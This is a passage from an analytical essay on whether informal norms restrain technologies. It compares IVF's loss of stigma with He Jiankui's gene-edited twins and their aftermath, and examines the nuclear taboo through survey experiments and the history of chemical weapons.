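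Hindsight may also distort how we see cloning. Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* says that human cloning had seemed inevitable since Dolly was born. When no clone appeared, people could naturally say that nobody had really wanted one. Levine may be right about demand, but his view would look just as convincing if the norm had discouraged people who wanted clones from saying so.

Maas's list cannot be used to estimate how often norms succeed, however, because other causes stopped many of the technologies on it. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky. Officials' conflicts of interest ended a French project for trains that ride on a cushion of air, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network. Treaties ended the American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Most of these count as restraint in the broad sense, but only some could be evidence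 for informal norms.

The opposite error is to look only at cases where norms succeeded. AI Impacts set out to study technologies that people had resisted or approached with caution, so its cases could not include one that everybody condemned and somebody built anyway. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it cannot show how often it works. A campaigner's list of cloning, geoengineering and a few abandoned weapons has the same problem. It leaves out norms that collapsed, such as the temperance movement's norm against alcohol, and it may include technologies that hardly anyone wanted.

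A fairer sample would start from a time when people were still arguing about the technologies. A researcher could take those that scientists or the public condemned in, say, the 1970s, keep the ones for which somebody had a working method and a willing buyer, and count how many went ahead. Nobody seems to have done this. Until somebody does, the technologies that the world gave up show that restraint is possible, but we can't use them to reliably estimate the odds that the next attempt will succeed.

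## What happens when someone breaks the norm: IVF and gene-edited babies

When someone breaks a norm, other people have to decide whether to punish the offender or follow the example. Prominent doctors and theologians condemned IVF before anyone had produced a child that way. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists said it would be irresponsible, for the time being, to make a gene-edited baby. People went ahead with both. The stigma of IVF largely faded, but the scientist who made the gene-edited babies went to prison.

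### How IVF lost its stigma

Robert Edwards, a Cambridge physiologist, and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, wanted to help women whose blocked fallopian tubes kept their eggs from reaching the womb. They planned to remove an egg, fertilise it in a dish and place the embryo in the womb. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund them. Leon Kass, who later argued against cloning, asked in a medical journal that year whether the procedure would be an unethical experiment on the unborn. Paul Ramsey called for a complete ban in 1972. Both argued that no doctor could rule out injuring the child, who could not consent to the risk.

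Animal experiments might make injury look less likely, but they could not fully answer this objection, because only the birth of human children could show whether they would be healthy. Edwards and Steptoe went ahead without their critics' agreement. British law did not forbid the work, private donors paid for it, and infertile women volunteered. After many failed attempts, a healthy baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978.

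Critics had been warning about damaged children, and now newspapers could print a picture of a healthy one with her parents, although one healthy baby is weak statistical evidence that a procedure is safe. Many other couples wanted a child of their own and, like the Browns, had no other way to have one. Any competent clinic could learn the technique, so these couples did not need a government or a scientific academy to change its position. American clinics offered IVF from the early 1980s, although the federal government did not fund the research. Each healthy birth weakened the safety objection and gave another family a reason to defend the procedure.

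Edwards won a Nobel Prize in 2010. By 2023 IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births, or about 96,000 babies, according to Undark. The Catholic Church still rejects IVF on moral grounds, but a doctor who offers it no longer risks disgrace among colleagues.

### The conditions scientists set in 2015

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants. It became a practical prospect with CRISPR, a tool that uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting protein to a chosen place in the DNA. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou used it to edit human embryos that could not have developed into babies. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) recounts that scientists disagreed sharply about his experiment but generally condemned any attempt to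 start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

That December, the American, British and Chinese science academies helped organise the first international summit on the subject. *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019) quotes the summit's concluding statement, which called clinical use "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

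The norm against making gene-edited babies was a "not yet" norm, and nobody was responsible for deciding when its conditions had been met. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable gene editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague", and it did not ask for an international ban. A scientist who wanted to proceed could take this as encouragement, although the committee had not approved any trial.

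### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who had specialised in reading DNA and had founded a company that built sequencing machines. He knew what the norm required. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) reports that he told a meeting in California in January 2017 that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to edit embryos for use in pregnancies. In the application, he compared the expected achievement with IVF and mentioned the Nobel Prize awarded for IVF.

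He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein on the surface of immune cells that most strains of HIV use to enter those cells. Some Europeans inherit a version called Δ32, which lacks 32 letters of the gene's DNA, and people with two copies are highly resistant to the virus.

The children did not need editing to be born without HIV. Clinics can already wash the virus out of sperm before fertilisation, and He Jiankui's team did so. He wanted to protect the children from infection later in life and from the discrimination their fathers had suffered. In *Gene-edited babies*, Wang and Yang (2019), two Chinese gene-editing researchers, answer that most people can avoid exposure to the virus. They therefore think the children were put at serious risk for no real benefit.

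#### Flaws in the editing

When CRISPR cuts DNA, the cell may rejoin the cut ends, often losing or adding a few letters. It may instead repair the cut by copying a template, which lets scientists write a chosen sequence. Wang and Yang found that He Jiankui had presented data only on the first kind of repair. His edits therefore produced new mutations whose effects nobody had studied in people, rather than the known Δ32 version.

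The pregnancy produced twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana. According to his data, both of Nana's copies of the gene were altered, but Lulu had one normal copy, which would still let HIV into her cells, so she was not immune. Her other copy lacked fifteen letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so losing fifteen removes five building blocks from the protein and leaves the rest of the gene readable. The shortened protein might also let HIV in.

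Another danger was mosaicism, in which some of a child's cells carry an edit and others do not. He tested a few cells from each embryo before transfer, but this cannot show what the remaining cells contain. Twelve of the nineteen embryos he tested still had an unedited copy of the gene. He grew a line of stem cells from a single edited embryo to look for accidental cuts elsewhere in the DNA. Wang and Yang say he would have needed several lines, from both edited and unedited embryos, because stem cells also acquire mutations as they grow. They worked from his slides because he had not published the experiment.

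#### Flaws in the consent

He and a postdoctoral researcher personally took the first two couples through the consent forms in a fifty-minute meeting. According to one form, the technique might produce a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS". *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* reports that the team did not discuss the technical terms with the parents or suggest other ways to prevent HIV. The team also offered them fertility treatment, care and daily allowances worth about $40,000 in total, which gave any couple who could not otherwise afford IVF a strong reason not to ask too many questions.

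### Who knew

Ryan Ferrell, who handled He Jiankui's publicity, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. Most of those whose reactions are on record disapproved. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised his company, warned him that he was "risking the health of the child you are editing". Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, said he had advised against the experiment and then urged him to get proper ethical approval. But when He Jiankui told them about the pregnancy, Quake congratulated him, and Mello replied that he would "rather not be kept in the loop".

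So the norm did influence what these scientists said in private, but none of those Greely names warned anyone in advance. One, Matthew Porteus of Stanford, said he had thought about telling someone but did not know whom to tell. Scientists are also used to keeping each other's unpublished work confidential, and a researcher who reports a rival may look self-interested or get sued. Greely suggests giving scientists a duty to report such work and creating a body to receive the reports, though he admits it would have to sort through many groundless complaints.

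Private disapproval failed to stop He Jiankui partly because he expected the public to react differently. Greely thinks he gambled that the world would treat him as a hero, or at least a pioneer. He also had commercial plans, and in August 2017 he asked Steve Lombardi, a consultant, to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company in China or Thailand. Lombardi found several who wanted to hear more, but He Jiankui withdrew before they met. A few worried emails were unlikely to stop him if he expected both fame and customers.

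### Who punished him

MIT Technology Review revealed the project on 26 November 2018, Chinese time, a day before the second international summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong. The Associated Press then reported that the twins had been born. Two days later He Jiankui presented his data to the summit. David Baltimore, the biologist who chaired the organising committee, told the audience that scientists had failed to regulate themselves.

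| Date | What happened to him | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2018 | His university disowned the experiment, and later dismissed him | A public university |
| 28 November 2018 | Public condemnation at the summit | Scientists |
| 29 November 2018 | An order to stop work | The Chinese government |
| 1 December 2018 | House arrest | Government agents |
| 30 December 2019 | Three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan | A Shenzhen court |

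The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) is the source for the order to stop work, and Christian's *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* (2022) is the source for the other dates. The court also gave two of He Jiankui's collaborators shorter sentences and smaller fines. Chinese state media announced the verdicts and confirmed that another woman had given birth to a third edited child.

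Scientists' disapproval ruined his reputation, and the state imprisoned him and took much of his money. The government acted within three days of the news, so nobody can say how much disapproval alone would have achieved. An older case suggests that a profession can seriously damage a scientist's career without a prison sentence. In 1980, Martin Cline, a scientist in Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients without approval. He lost positions and grants, and Greely says that his career never recovered.

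Greely wanted the same to happen to He Jiankui, mainly to deter imitators. He urged colleagues to shun him, journals to reject his papers and funders to turn him away "for a long, long time". Such sanctions can repair a norm. A breach shows that the forbidden act is possible and makes people doubt whether anyone still cares about the norm, and visible punishment removes that doubt. Punishment works best if people see the offender as a criminal or a cheat rather than someone ahead of his time.

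But calling He Jiankui a rogue also made it easier to ignore everyone else who had known about his project. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told *Science* that He "had an awful lot of company" for a rogue. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate at Rice University, attended the consent meeting. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a later STAT report that Deem had regularly received data about the research subjects. Deem's lawyers deny this. Rice investigated Deem, and he left the university. Few others suffered any visible penalty for keeping quiet, so a scientist who hears about a similar project today has only slightly more reason to report it.

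The court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what he had done but, as Zou and colleagues explain, attached no specific charge or sentence to it. The state therefore had to use a law about unlicensed doctors to punish a breach of research ethics.

### Why the two breaches ended differently

Louise Brown's birth publicly answered the main objection to IVF, but nobody outside China can check on the gene-edited children. In 2022, Christian found no information about their health. Keeping their identities private is right for them, but it also prevents anyone from being reassured by how they are doing.

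Louise Brown's parents also had no good alternative to IVF, whereas He Jiankui's volunteers could have had healthy children through ordinary fertility treatment, so his experiment gave other couples no reason to demand gene editing. Edwards and Steptoe had published their research for years before 1978, which let critics follow it and other doctors learn from it. He Jiankui worked in secret, and the data he eventually showed made specialists think less of him.

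All of this made him easy to punish, but the next person to break the norm may attract more sympathy. Suppose a careful team edited an embryo for a couple who could not otherwise have a healthy child of their own, and published good evidence that the baby was well. Many people who condemned He Jiankui would find it much harder to condemn this team. We can learn little from the events of 2018 about whether the norm would survive such a case.

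### From a moratorium to a "pathway"

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He Jiankui, but they also changed the norm. They said in their statement that trials were still too risky, but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. Greely noticed that they had dropped the call for broad societal consensus, and thought this would sound as if scientists meant to make the decision themselves and let the public comment.

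In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other scientists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. The American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission rather than adopt the proposal. In 2020 the commission recommended how to oversee a move to clinical use. Greely, who wanted public acceptance to come first, still saw little point in the word "moratorium". Earlier statements had told scientists not to proceed until certain conditions were met, and most leading countries had made the work illegal. He called the demand partly "political theater", though he conceded that accepting the word might be good tactics.

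He is right that the two positions forbade the same thing in 2019, but they give investors different expectations. Under a moratorium, a company has to stay away until somebody lifts it, while under a pathway it knows what evidence to collect. Christian raises a related concern about who draws up the pathway. Many leading CRISPR scientists have founded or advised companies that use the technology, and they often do not disclose this when they campaign on how to regulate it. Their advice may still be right, but this is a reason not to let them decide alone whether the conditions have been met.

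The International Society for Stem Cell Research also softened its language in 2021, moving heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The World Health Organization published a framework for governing genome editing the same year and planned to review progress after three years. It had released no such review by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*. The organisers of the third summit, held in London in March 2023, still considered heritable editing unacceptable at that time. They also discussed treatments that edit a patient's ordinary body cells, which do not affect descendants, and said the high cost of gene therapies was unsustainable.

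American regulators approved the first therapy of that kind later in 2023, which gave the companies behind such treatments a reason to defend the norm. In May 2025 three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global halt to heritable editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) warns that moving too early could damage the credibility of the whole field. The organisations want stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for people who break the norm, and limits on those people's access to equipment and materials. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force.

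Their self-interest may make the campaign more durable, since they have members and money at stake. But they want both a ten-year halt and certain conditions met, and the conditions may still be unmet when the ten years end. In November 2025, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* asked for safety data from several generations of monkeys before anyone proceeds. Macaques take several years to reach breeding age, so those experiments could easily outlast the halt. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* again argued for a halt of at least ten years.

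Some critics think this debate gives scientists too much control over what gets asked. *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), a statement by the organisers of another international summit, calls for deliberation that does not put science and technology first and that reconsiders the limits of research. If these critics got their way, proof of safety would no longer be enough to reopen the question.

### Law, money and experiments in late 2026

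The law restricts heritable editing far more than it did in 2018. China's revised Civil Code, which took effect in January 2021, covers research on human genes and embryos. In March 2021 it became a crime there to implant an edited embryo in a person or an animal. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* says that China's earlier rules were often criticised for weak enforcement, and that its reforms are typical of governments that act after a scandal. China's 2024 ethical guidelines call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible, but would allow officials to consider it once it was safe and had broad social support, which are nearly the same conditions as in 2015.

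No country is known to permit the creation of gene-edited babies. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries, cited by Zou and colleagues, 70 had policies against it. Britain's fertility law prohibits it. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications through a clause in a spending law that legislators have to renew. South Africa's health guidelines of May 2024 are worded more encouragingly than other countries' rules.

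The main American and Chinese public science funders will not support heritable editing, so the new money is private. In 2025 reporters identified three start-ups that wanted to edit embryos: Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Tie had been personally involved with He Jiankui after his release, but she says he has no part in her company.

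Preventive has raised $30 million, and its backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that draws on reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Independent, says the company has considered doing early research in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company doesn't currently plan to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials.

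The experiments are still at an early stage, and Origin is testing its editing tools on stem cells taken from the donated embryos. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, are more precise than the version of CRISPR that He Jiankui used. According to NPR, most scientists still think it is too early to try to create a baby from an edited embryo, and some think it may never be safe. Nobody has publicly shown that another edited child has been born since the three in China.

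Some would-be parents are already involved. Nicole Ezra carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer and had most of her large intestine removed when she was thirteen. She and her husband donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in the company. Their case is sympathetic, like the Browns', but it also shows why demand may be smaller than Tie's figure of hundreds of millions suggests. A parent with one copy of such a mutation passes it to half of their embryos on average, so doctors can usually select a healthy one. The Ezras had an embryo selected this way but lost the pregnancy. Editing would mainly help couples who produce too few embryos to choose from, and the rare couples whose embryos would all be affected.

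Companies would have a much larger market if they sold enhancement, such as higher intelligence, than if they sold only disease prevention. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, suspects that enhancement is the private companies' real aim. Tie denies this about her own company. Enhancement would also attract more opposition, so a company has good reason to begin with families like the Ezras, whatever it hopes to do later.

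### Did the breach strengthen the norm?

On one reading, He Jiankui's experiment strengthened the norm. Governments turned guidelines into criminal law, and his punishment showed ambitious scientists what they risked. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not get approval and has not gone ahead. The American start-ups promise openness and say safety comes first, as companies would if they expected a penalty for moving too soon.

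The other reading is that the norm was always going to weaken, and the breach exposed this. Most of the criticism in 2018 concerned bad technique, secrecy and the lack of medical need, and a better team could avoid all three. Professional bodies have since moved from prohibiting the practice towards allowing it under certain conditions, and investors have put money into the field before those conditions are met.

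Even the stigma on He Jiankui has faded in places. Vesti.bg, summarising a New York Times interview from January 2026, reports that he lives in a government-backed research centre near Beijing, in a flat paid for by a sponsor he will not name. He says he has resumed gene editing, but only in mice, and that a state-funded academy in Shenzhen has offered him a job. The authorities have taken his passport but let him speak freely. Benjamin Hurlbut, an American scholar who has known him for years, thinks China now sees him as a potential asset.

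The law against editing embryos is stronger than it was in 2018, and acting early or in secret has become more dangerous. Among scientists, however, the belief that nobody should edit embryos even if it became safe seems weaker, though many never held it. A change of policy would not by itself show that the 2015 norm had failed, because the norm would have worked if researchers had first proved the technique safe and the public had accepted it after a real debate. It would have failed if someone went ahead because a company had decided on its own that the technique was ready.

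The most informative test of the norm against gene-edited babies would be the birth of a healthy edited child, in a country with loose rules, to parents who had no good alternative. This kind of event ended the stigma on IVF. The norm would have survived it if journals still refused the work, investors withdrew and the parents' own government prosecuted the clinic, but not if other clinics started taking bookings. News about Lulu and Nana, who were born in October 2018, could also shift opinion in either direction.

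Smaller signs may come sooner. Congress will have to decide whether to keep its ban as the editing tools improve. If it drops the ban, it matters whether it does so after a public debate or quietly in a spending bill. Scientists who now object on safety grounds will have to say whether they have any other objection. The three therapy organisations will face the same question in 2035, when the ten-year moratorium they called for would end.

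## Norms against weapons that states want

Norms against weapons show what happens when powerful actors badly want to break a norm. A government that uses a forbidden weapon may believe that the weapon will save its soldiers or even the country, and it has much less to fear from the law than He Jiankui, whose own government could put him in prison.

### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

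No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki, although many American leaders in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them", as Tannenwald recounts. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought that small nuclear weapons for the battlefield would inevitably gain "conventional" status. History seemed to support these expectations, since armies had come to accept most new weapons once they had them.

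The usual explanation is deterrence, since a country that launches a nuclear weapon risks getting one back. Deterrence explains much of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, but less of the restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) calls the deterrence account "either wrong or incomplete". Tannenwald's later book of the same title examines four occasions when American leaders considered using the bomb: Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. They used it only against Japan, before any taboo existed. North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but North Korea and North Vietnam were allied with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union, so there was some deterrence in those two wars.

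The taboo's history also counts against the idea that the nuclear powers invented it for their own convenience. In 1953 President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that he and Dulles agreed that the taboo had to be destroyed. Pressure for the taboo came from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States resisted every effort to ban the use of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald finds that a tentative taboo had emerged before the superpowers reached their strategic stalemate in the 1960s, so the stalemate could have strengthened the taboo but not started it.

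Later agreements made the taboo harder to break. Groups of countries declared their regions free of nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised not to use them against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each agreement added a forum in which a government would have to defend a decision to use the bomb. The US Army and Marine Corps also gave up their nuclear weapons. The norm became easier to keep as the United States built up conventional weapons that commanders could use where they might once have wanted nuclear ones.

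International law has also moved partway toward prohibiting nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using them would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. A treaty banning the weapons came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

People who explain non-use by prudence accept much of this history but think leaders worried mainly about consequences. Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs during the Gulf War, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked for a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. It found that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread out in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. A commander who read this had a good reason not to use them, whatever he thought of their morality.

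Tannenwald can reply that such practical judgements do not explain why officials treated the bomb as a separate category. Some theorists think the category needs no explanation, because "no nuclear weapons" is the easiest limit for enemies to agree on. She answers that this limit did not exist at first and that people had to create it.

None of the cases after 1945 cleanly separates morality from prudence. A clean test would need a war in which a nuclear strike was plainly the best military option, carried little risk of retaliation and set no dangerous precedent. Accurate low-yield warheads could make such a case more likely, because they might destroy a buried target while killing few civilians. Using one might then be acceptable to a leader who objects mainly to mass killing, but not to one who regards every nuclear weapon as forbidden, whatever its yield.

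### What Americans say they would accept

For a long time, opinion polls seemed to show that the American public had absorbed the nuclear taboo. In August 1945, 85% approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but by 2015 only 46% thought it had been right, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). The desire for revenge fell proportionally even more. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that the share of Americans who wished the country had quickly dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender fell from 22.7% in November 1945 to 2.9% in 2015.

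But these polls were about an old war against a country that is now an ally, and respondents did not have to choose between using the bomb and saving the lives of American soldiers. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested how people would choose in a new crisis. Respondents read about an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear weapon, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on it. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to work. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies, which fits the prudence account better than a taboo.

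The best-known experiment recreates the choice of 1945 in a hypothetical war with Iran. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a survey that the polling firm YouGov carried out in July 2015, with a sample of 620 people according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. Respondents read a mock news article, which The National Interest describes in *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017). In the article, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States has invaded, lost 10,000 soldiers and become stuck. The president can march on Tehran and lose 20,000 more American lives, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock the government into surrender.

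| Alternative to the march on Tehran | Preferred it | 
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 2 million civilians | 47.7% |

Just over 59% said they would support a president who ordered either nuclear strike, even if they would have chosen differently themselves. A large majority of those in favour of a strike said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility, because they had not overthrown their government.

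The first two rows of the table measure the aversion to nuclear weapons most directly, since only the type of weapon changes and the number of deaths stays the same. The difference is about eleven percentage points. This is evidence of a modest norm against nuclear weapons, far from a taboo that keeps most people from considering their use. The norm against killing civilians was weaker, since two-thirds of respondents preferred to bomb a city with conventional weapons.

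Another version offered a deal to end the war without the march or the bomb. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, would lose his political power but stay on as a spiritual leader, safe from prosecution. Preble reports that 41.1% chose this deal, while 40.3% still preferred to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon. A wish to save American soldiers cannot explain why people preferred the bomb to the deal, because the deal would have saved them too. Preble attributes the preference to a desire for vengeance.

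#### Later experiments

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports the newest and largest test of the Iran scenario, with 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024. The researchers varied how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued. When the article respondents read did not mention troop deaths, 13.8% chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When 40,000 soldiers were at risk, 50% did. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only a hundred soldiers.

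About 70% of all choices in this study were nonetheless for the ground war, and many people gave moral reasons for refusing the bomb. Support for the bomb was lower than in 2015, but this doesn't show that the norm has grown stronger, because the sample and most of the conditions were different. The new sample came from a panel of people paid to take online surveys, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats requested, and most of the new conditions put fewer soldiers at risk.

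Each respondent also answered eight questions on topics such as the death penalty, abortion and whether some people deserve to suffer. Those with the most punitive views were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those with the least punitive. Punitive views account for most of the difference between the parties. Overall, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats chose the strike that would kill 100,000 people, but among highly punitive respondents the figures were 46.9% and 46.7%. Support for a norm of this kind varies within a country, so whether it holds in a crisis depends heavily on who is in office.

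The researchers also later offered the smaller strike to people who had first seen only the ground war and the strike that would kill 2 million. Total support for using nuclear weapons then rose from 27.6% to 40%. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". A norm has a serious weakness if people will abandon it when they are offered a middle option. The same thing could happen in a president's briefing, where a very destructive plan might make a less destructive one look moderate.

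A US National Security Council paper from 1950, quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that doubts about the justice of a nuclear war would be proportionately more common abroad than in the United States, particularly in Western Europe. Schwartz tested how the public in the United States and India reacted to nuclear use. Lawfare reports that people supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country as much as use by their own government, with support ranging from 37% to 54%. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

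### From the public to the president

Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering using nuclear weapons during a war. Their evidence supports this fairly well. If most voters would back the decision, a president has little reason to refrain out of fear of the next election.

It is much harder to conclude from surveys that presidents themselves feel no taboo. In Tannenwald's account, the taboo had much of its effect in private deliberations among a small number of officials. Those officials had studied the effects of nuclear weapons and would have to live with having used them, while a survey respondent spends a few minutes on an article about an imaginary war. War games are closer to real decisions. Reid Pauly studied records of American games from the Cold War and found in 2018 that the officials and officers who played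 them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes. Their own experiment, in the weeks before the 2016 election, used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. Washington Monthly makes a related point about the Iran study, in which the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff offered no opinion. In a real crisis, generals, former presidents and allied governments would speak out, and many voters would follow them. This could reduce support for a strike, or increase it if the president's own party rallied in support.

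The scenario also encourages support for using the bomb in other ways. Iran strikes first, and respondents learn that the bomb could save all the soldiers who would otherwise die. Preble doubts that Americans would be equally willing to use it if their own country had started the war. Sagan and Valentino think surveys instead understate support, because nobody reading one feels the urgency and anger of 1945. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, accepts that researchers have assembled an impressive body of evidence but argues that its theoretical basis is too weak to explain past restraint or predict the future.

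The surveys refute the strong claim that ordinary Americans find nuclear use unthinkable, but they don't show what stopped the officials who made the decisions. A norm held by a few hundred officials can be effective for decades, but it is more fragile than one held by a whole society because an election can replace most of those officials at once.

### How gas became disreputable

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the main study of the subject, traces the prohibition on gas to a peace conference at The Hague in 1899, where governments agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. They gave up little, because hardly any such shells existed. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders instead of shells, and claimed to have kept to the wording of the agreement. Both sides then used gas until the end of the war.

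The promise had failed completely, but Price thinks it still mattered because it had marked gas as a separate kind of weapon that a government needed an excuse to use. Nobody had set high explosives apart in this way, though they killed far more people. After the war, the American chemical industry and the army's gas specialists exaggerated what gas could do to cities, hoping to win protection and money, but their claims frightened the public into supporting a ban. Gas also resembled poison, which people had long despised as a dishonourable weapon.

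Governments that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 promised not to use chemical or biological weapons in war. They could still make and store these weapons, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so the protocol was in effect a promise not to use them first.

The main armies in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. All of them had stocks of it, so each had reason to fear retaliation. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that this fear alone does not adequately explain the restraint. The United States could have gassed Japanese soldiers in their island tunnels with much less risk of retaliation, but President Roosevelt had publicly ruled out using gas first. Many officers also disliked gas because it drifted with the wind and slowed their own troops, and they had made few plans to use it. Here too the norm is hard to separate from military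 convenience, because an army that expects never to use gas does not learn to use it well.

When states did use gas, they generally chose victims who could not retaliate in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, and faced very few consequences at the time. If disapproval had been the main restraint, the victim's ability to retaliate should have mattered much less. This pattern is the best evidence that deterrence accounted for much of the restraint.

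#### Inspectors, Syria and Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and went much further than the protocol. Its members may not develop, produce or possess chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Governments took almost seventy years to move from a promise not to use chemical weapons to a treaty that banned possessing them. They agreed on the treaty after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia no longer saw much need for gas.

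Syria had not joined the convention when rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia pressed its ally Syria to give up the weapons. Syria joined within weeks and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it had not declared everything. International investigators later held its government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets after each attack, and Britain and France joined in the second time. Russia used its veto at the United Nations to end the mandate of the investigators who had reported on Khan Shaykhun.

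Syria always denied using the weapons, which suggests that its government knew the norm, but it went on breaking the norm for years. Its ruler was losing a civil war and his opponents already wanted to overthrow him, so he had little reputation left to protect. The inspectors achieved something that condemnation had not, because the chemicals they removed could not be used later. They could do less about chlorine, which any country may own for purifying water.

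The allegations from the war in Ukraine concern weaker agents. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and of using tear gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories have since found a type of tear gas in samples that Ukraine supplied from the front, without saying who had used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian use had become widespread. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of similar acts.

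If the accusations are true, Russia is avoiding the most notorious chemical weapons but using milder ones whose use is easier to deny. This can gradually weaken a norm without a breach as shocking as the sarin attack on Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, and using tear gas in trenches draws much less condemnation than that attack did.

### The Soviet programme that disapproval did not reach

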